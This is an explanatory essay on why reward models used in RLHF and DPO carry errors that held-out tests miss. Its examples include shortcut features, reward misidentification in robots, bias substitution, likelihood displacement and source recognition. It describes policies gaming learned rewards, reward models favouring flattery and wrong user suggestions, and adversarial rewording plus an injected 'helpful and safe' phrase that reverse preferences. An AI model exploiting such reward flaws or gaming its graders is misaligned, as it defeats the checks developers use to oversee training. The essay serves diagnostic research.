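Developers usually test a reward model on labels held out from training. Those labels come from the same kinds of pairs as the training labels, so if the pairs never differed in some important way, the test will not reveal errors in how the model judges that difference. The trained model can then carry errors that developers find only by testing it on different pairs or on the policy's own outputs.

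### Preferences that no pair tested

Suppose people value correctness and length. A right answer is worth 3 points more than a wrong one, and each extra 50 words is worth 0.2 points. The policy already answers most of the collector's prompts correctly, so both candidates in every pair are right, and one is 50 words longer. The longer answer wins 55% of the time.

Each label changes the weights along the feature difference $d$, and the entry for correctness is zero in every pair. The weight on correctness therefore stays where it started, no matter how many labels there are. The weight on length settles at $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.2, which is the true value. But if the weight on correctness started at zero, a wrong answer five units longer than a right one scores one point higher. The reward model then gives the wrong answer a 73% chance of being preferred, although people would choose it only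 12% of the time.

Training the policy magnifies the reward model's mistake. Suppose the reward model scores a long wrong answer one point above a short right one. With a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.1, that lead multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 22,000. If the reference model gives the wrong answer 1% of the time and the right one 99% of the time, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 99.6% of the time.

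A test on held-out pairs of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the reward model would predict 55% of the labels correctly and no model could do better on those pairs. The developer needs pairs of equally long answers in which one is right and the other wrong. A reward model with no weight on correctness gets half of these right. Once the developer knows what is missing, the repair takes few labels, since about 90 on such pairs would be enough to estimate the weight of 3 with a standard error of 0.5.

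Real reward models start from a language model that already represents much about text, and labels from other prompts may teach them something about correctness, so a weight of exactly zero is an extreme case. More often, the labels contain some information about a preference but not enough to separate it from other differences between the responses.

### High test accuracy and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how large the difference between test accuracy and behaviour can be. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot movements, labelled by a program with access to the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

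| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A fault in the reinforcement learning cannot explain the failures, because the learned reward scored the failing policies above the successful ones. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, while others call it reward confusion.

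The feeding task is much like the length example. In nearly all the recorded movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its distance to the mouth and its signed position along the line of approach rose and fell together. The reward model learned the signed position, which scores a spoon behind the patient's head as better than one at the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the head. Comparisons that included a few movements behind the head would have separated the two features.

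In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The trained robot folded its arm and spun far faster than any movement in that data, so the speed term outweighed everything else in the predicted reward. Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, from the reward model's input improved the policy, but a developer must first work out which features are irrelevant.

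An error in the reward leads to over-optimization, in which further training raises the predicted reward while true quality falls. The reward model may be nearly right about the responses people compared, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which often lies outside the range of those responses. Tien and colleagues measured this for reward models trained on noisy labels. These models were closer to the true reward than models trained on perfect labels on the training movements, but further from it on the movements the policies later produced. Noise is known to pull predictions towards 50%, but here it also made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high.

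A developer can check for over-optimization without training a policy by sampling many candidates, keeping the one with the highest predicted reward and checking its true quality. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are wrong, lengths vary with a standard deviation of one unit, and wrong answers are on average one unit longer. If the reward model rewards only length, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is wrong about 56% of the time. This drop from 80% correct to 44% is easy to see even in a sample of 50 prompts.

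The robot experiments also show that similar pairs are not the only cause of these errors. The robots' movements ranged from expert to random, so the pairs differed a lot in quality, but they lacked variety in particular respects, such as the side from which the spoon approached. Near-duplicates can leave such a gap in a dataset, but a dataset full of strong contrasts can have it too.

### Shortcuts that pay only on the training pairs

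A shortcut feature is a surface trait that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't what people wanted. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained to get the coin could learn to run right instead.

Preference labels allow the same substitution. Suppose people value correctness at 3 points and each unit of length at 0.2, as in the earlier example, and the better answer in every pair is both correct and one unit longer. The labels then show only that the two differences together are worth 3.2 points. Ordinary gradient training that starts with both weights at zero splits this total evenly, giving each trait a weight of 1.6. The trained model scores a wrong answer two units longer 1.6 points above a right one, although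 people would score it 2.6 points below. This error occurs because the two traits always differ together, even though the answers in each pair contrast strongly.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes length, an agreeable tone and flattery as instances of one problem, shortcut behavior. If most preferred responses in the training data agree with the user, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding agreement. It will then fail on prompts where the user is wrong.

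In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for length bias. They used three answers to each grade-school mathematics problem: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a correct one padded to about 477. A model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded. The oldest model preferred long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes chose the incorrect answer over the padded correct one because it was shorter. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

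The same reward models had other biases. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise get right, the models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Moving the correct answer to another place in a list of options changed the results by 2% to 28%.

Fein and colleagues reduced the simpler biases without retraining the reward model. To correct for length, they averaged the model's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, then removed the direction of the difference from every new activation. The method worked for length and for expressions of uncertainty, but not for agreement with the user, because removing the tendency to accept wrong suggestions also reduced the tendency to accept right ones.

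### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Correcting one bias can make a policy worse in another respect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty proportional to the answer's length from the reward. The table compares training without a penalty to training with the strongest one, averaged over four runs.

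| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have called the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues favour the explanation that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take words, and that the reward model already scored confident answers higher. The runs without a penalty stayed at the starting model's level of confidence and accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that greater confidence lowered accuracy, because shorter answers also leave less room for working something out, which could lower accuracy directly.

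A short calculation can reproduce the mechanism. If the features of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $g$, the best policy under the KL penalty shifts the average features by $\Sigma g/\beta$. In this example, length and confidence are measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of −0.5, since hedged answers are longer. The reward model gives length a weight of 0.2 and confidence a weight of 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

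| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights | +1.5 | 0 |
| Length weight removed | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The reward for length had been cancelling the reward for confidence. When the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by one standard deviation, though the reward model's weight on confidence stays the same.

No test on a fixed set of responses can show that a correction has removed a bias from the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can give identical results on such a test, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The cases in their proof differ only in the reference model, and therefore in the responses that the trained policy will produce. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or pick the best of many samples,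 then measuring the true quality, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting responses, and repeating this with at least two reference models. This test can still miss a bias in any trait it doesn't measure. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked, and five lowered true quality in at least one setting.

A feature's correlation with the labels in the training data does not prove that the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on text classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. It used a language model to edit a suspicious feature out of a sentence without changing the correct label, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten features correlated with the labels, one classifier relied on nine, and another trained on the same data relied on six. The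 same method would work on a reward model, for example by shortening an answer without removing any content and measuring how much the score changes. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes such edits during reward model training and gives less weight to pairs whose predicted winner changes easily.

None of this work varied how similar the compared responses were, so it does not establish that similar pairs cause shortcuts in deployed reward models. The mathematics does prove that a model cannot learn how much to weight correctness from pairs that never differ in it, because the labels then reflect only whatever small preference separates the responses. Close pairs plausibly produced some of the length biases this way, and HelpSteer2's instruction to prefer the shorter of two tied responses is one possible source. But a dataset in which good answers are usually longer would also produce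 a length bias, even if the paired responses were very different.

### Scores that change with the wording

A reward model should give two phrasings of the same answer nearly the same score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for phrasings that break this rule, which finds the words that most affect a score, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeats until the reward model's preference reverses. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model preferred a reply that suggested breathing exercises to one in which the assistant was glad the user enjoyed alcohol. After light rewording of both replies, it preferred the second. Adding "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to a wrong answer, and a warning to the right one, could also reverse a preference.

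The study kept only cases in which the attack succeeded, so it cannot show how often ordinary rewording does this. *reWordBench* (2025) is better evidence for that, because it measured how much accuracy fell when a standard test was changed in ways that preserve meaning. Many reward models lost substantial accuracy, including under natural changes, and some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below chance.

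Near-duplicate pairs could contribute to this instability, though no experiment here isolates their effect. A reward model that trains repeatedly on a forced choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." learns to score one phrasing above the other. In *reWordBench*, training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, even to changes other than paraphrasing. This amounts to training on near-duplicates labelled as ties, which suggests that a pair can be useful when labelled as a tie even if a forced choice on it would do harm.

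A developer can measure instability by writing several paraphrases of each candidate and comparing the spread of their scores with the gap between candidates. If the scores for each response's paraphrases have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average gap between two responses is also 0.5, the scores put a randomly chosen pair of phrasings in the wrong order 24% of the time. With an average gap of 3, this almost never happens. A rule that selects pairs with small predicted gaps will therefore pick many pairs whose predicted order depends on phrasing.

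In a trained reward model, errors caused by paraphrasing are harder to repair than errors caused by added stock phrases. The best method in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* adds a learned correction to each score. On a dataset about harmless responses, it restored the right order in 81% to 100% of the cases with added phrases, but in only 21% to 65% of those with paraphrases, where the misleading words are spread through the text.

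### When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely

DPO can go wrong on similar pairs even if every label is correct. Its loss depends on the difference between two scores, so the loss falls whenever the rejected response loses probability faster than the preferred one, even if both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be harmless rewordings or much worse responses.

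The first experiment used the simplest possible case, with one prompt asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and single-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" to "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" to "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
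| OLMo 1B | "No" to "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" to "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

The probability went to other spellings of the preferred word when the two words had opposite meanings, but much of it could go to a word that meant the opposite of the preferred one when the two were similar in meaning.

Training on two similar responses can make an opposite response more likely because of how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the developer prefers "No" to "Never", and the vectors have two entries, for negation and emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1). A step of that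 size lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, so "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never". But it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" began with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, the probability of "Yes" rises to 46% after one step and 87% after two. Subtracting the two similar vectors removed most of what they had in common, which was the negation that the developer wanted to keep.

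The most direct evidence that similar candidates do serious damage comes from a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model being trained. They preferred refusals to answers that complied, and used a small reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but it cut the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

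Earlier in 2024, Pal and colleagues, who developed the Smaug models, had linked the problem to pairs with a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. They added a term to the loss to keep the probability of the preferred response from falling. Razin and colleagues tested edit distance on UltraFeedback and found that it did not predict displacement. But UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so it may contain few of the almost identical pairs that the theory concerns.

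Their own measure uses the model's internal states. If $h^+$ is the sum of the states over the preferred response and $h^-$ the sum over the rejected one, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2.$$

When models were trained on separate groups of 512 pairs, the groups with higher CHES scores always had larger falls in the preferred responses' probability. In the groups with the lowest scores, the probability rose. In the safety experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response prevented the fall in probability but raised refusals less. Keeping more than 15% of the pairs brought the problem back, so a collector would have had to discard at least 85% of the labels they had paid for.

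Later studies agree that training can lower the preferred response's probability, but they differ on the cause. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that this can happen when the two responses are similar. Kim and colleagues found that one update on one pair raised the probability, as intended, and suspect that updates on related responses interfere with one another in larger datasets. The two results are compatible because the probability in the *Stable Preference Optimization* runs rose slowly before it declined, and a one-step test would show only the rise.

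*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead attributes the fall in the probability of preferred responses to continued pressure on rejected responses that are already improbable. In a small Pythia model, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 and that of rejected ones by 26.35. The preferred responses became about 150,000 times less likely, even as their lead over the rejected ones grew. Most of the probability moved to outputs that were already the most likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the fall to the updates that push rejected responses down, which grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix the problem by changing the penalty that ties the policy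 to the reference model.

One pair of similar words is enough to cause the problem, so similarity is a proven cause, but not the only one. The harm also depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses are correct in mathematics, so probability that leaves the preferred answer is likely to land on a wrong one. The preferred response can keep its lead over the rejected one while this happens, so a developer should also track its log-probability and read samples from the trained policy to see where the probability went.

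### Learning to recognise the source

Strong contrast can cause a different error when one model writes most of the winners and another writes most of the losers, because a reward model can then learn to recognise the writer instead of judging quality. This probably happened with DeltaQwen's pairs, which produced a strong policy but a very poor reward model. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with GPT-4o's responses as winners made models less safe. Across all the models they trained on seven kinds of pairs, attacks tended to succeed more often when a simple classifier could more easily separate the winners from the losers.

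The clearest measurements come from video. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of two generated videos people preferred, using only the names of the generators. Their predictions matched 74% to 78% of the human labels on three public tests. VideoReward, a reward model trained on human labels, matched between 51% and 73% on the same tests. A reward model can therefore do well on these tests by learning which generator made a video.

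Li and colleagues tested which differences reward models can detect by building pairs that differ in one property. For example, they cut a video into six segments and shuffled them, so both versions had the same frames in a different order. People identified the original every time. The best of nine reward models did so 60.8% of the time, and six were at or below chance. Giving the models more frames did not help most of them, and none of the five public tests predicted which models would do well.

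The evidence that finished reward models recognise the source of a response is weaker for text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on, whichever preference data they were trained on. Fein and colleagues measured how closely rewards followed the typical style of each of ten language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, though each reward model had correlations with an absolute value of 0.2 to 0.4 for some individual styles.

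A developer can repeat Li and colleagues' check by predicting each label from the names of the two source models. If the reward model is barely more accurate than that prediction, the developer can test it on pairs from a single source to see whether it has learned anything else.

Pairs from a single source can also be good training data. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on 160,000 constructed pairs with no human labels. On one of the public tests, it scored 3.8 points higher than VideoReward, which started from the same base model and had more pairs, all labelled by people. In five of the eight types of constructed pair, one generator made both videos. Leaving out the other three types lowered the reward model's score by less than two points on each of three tests of human preference. The videos in these pairs were extremely similar, but they differed in something that people care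 about, and the way each pair was made guaranteed the right label. Two samples from a collapsed policy usually have neither such a difference nor a guaranteed label.
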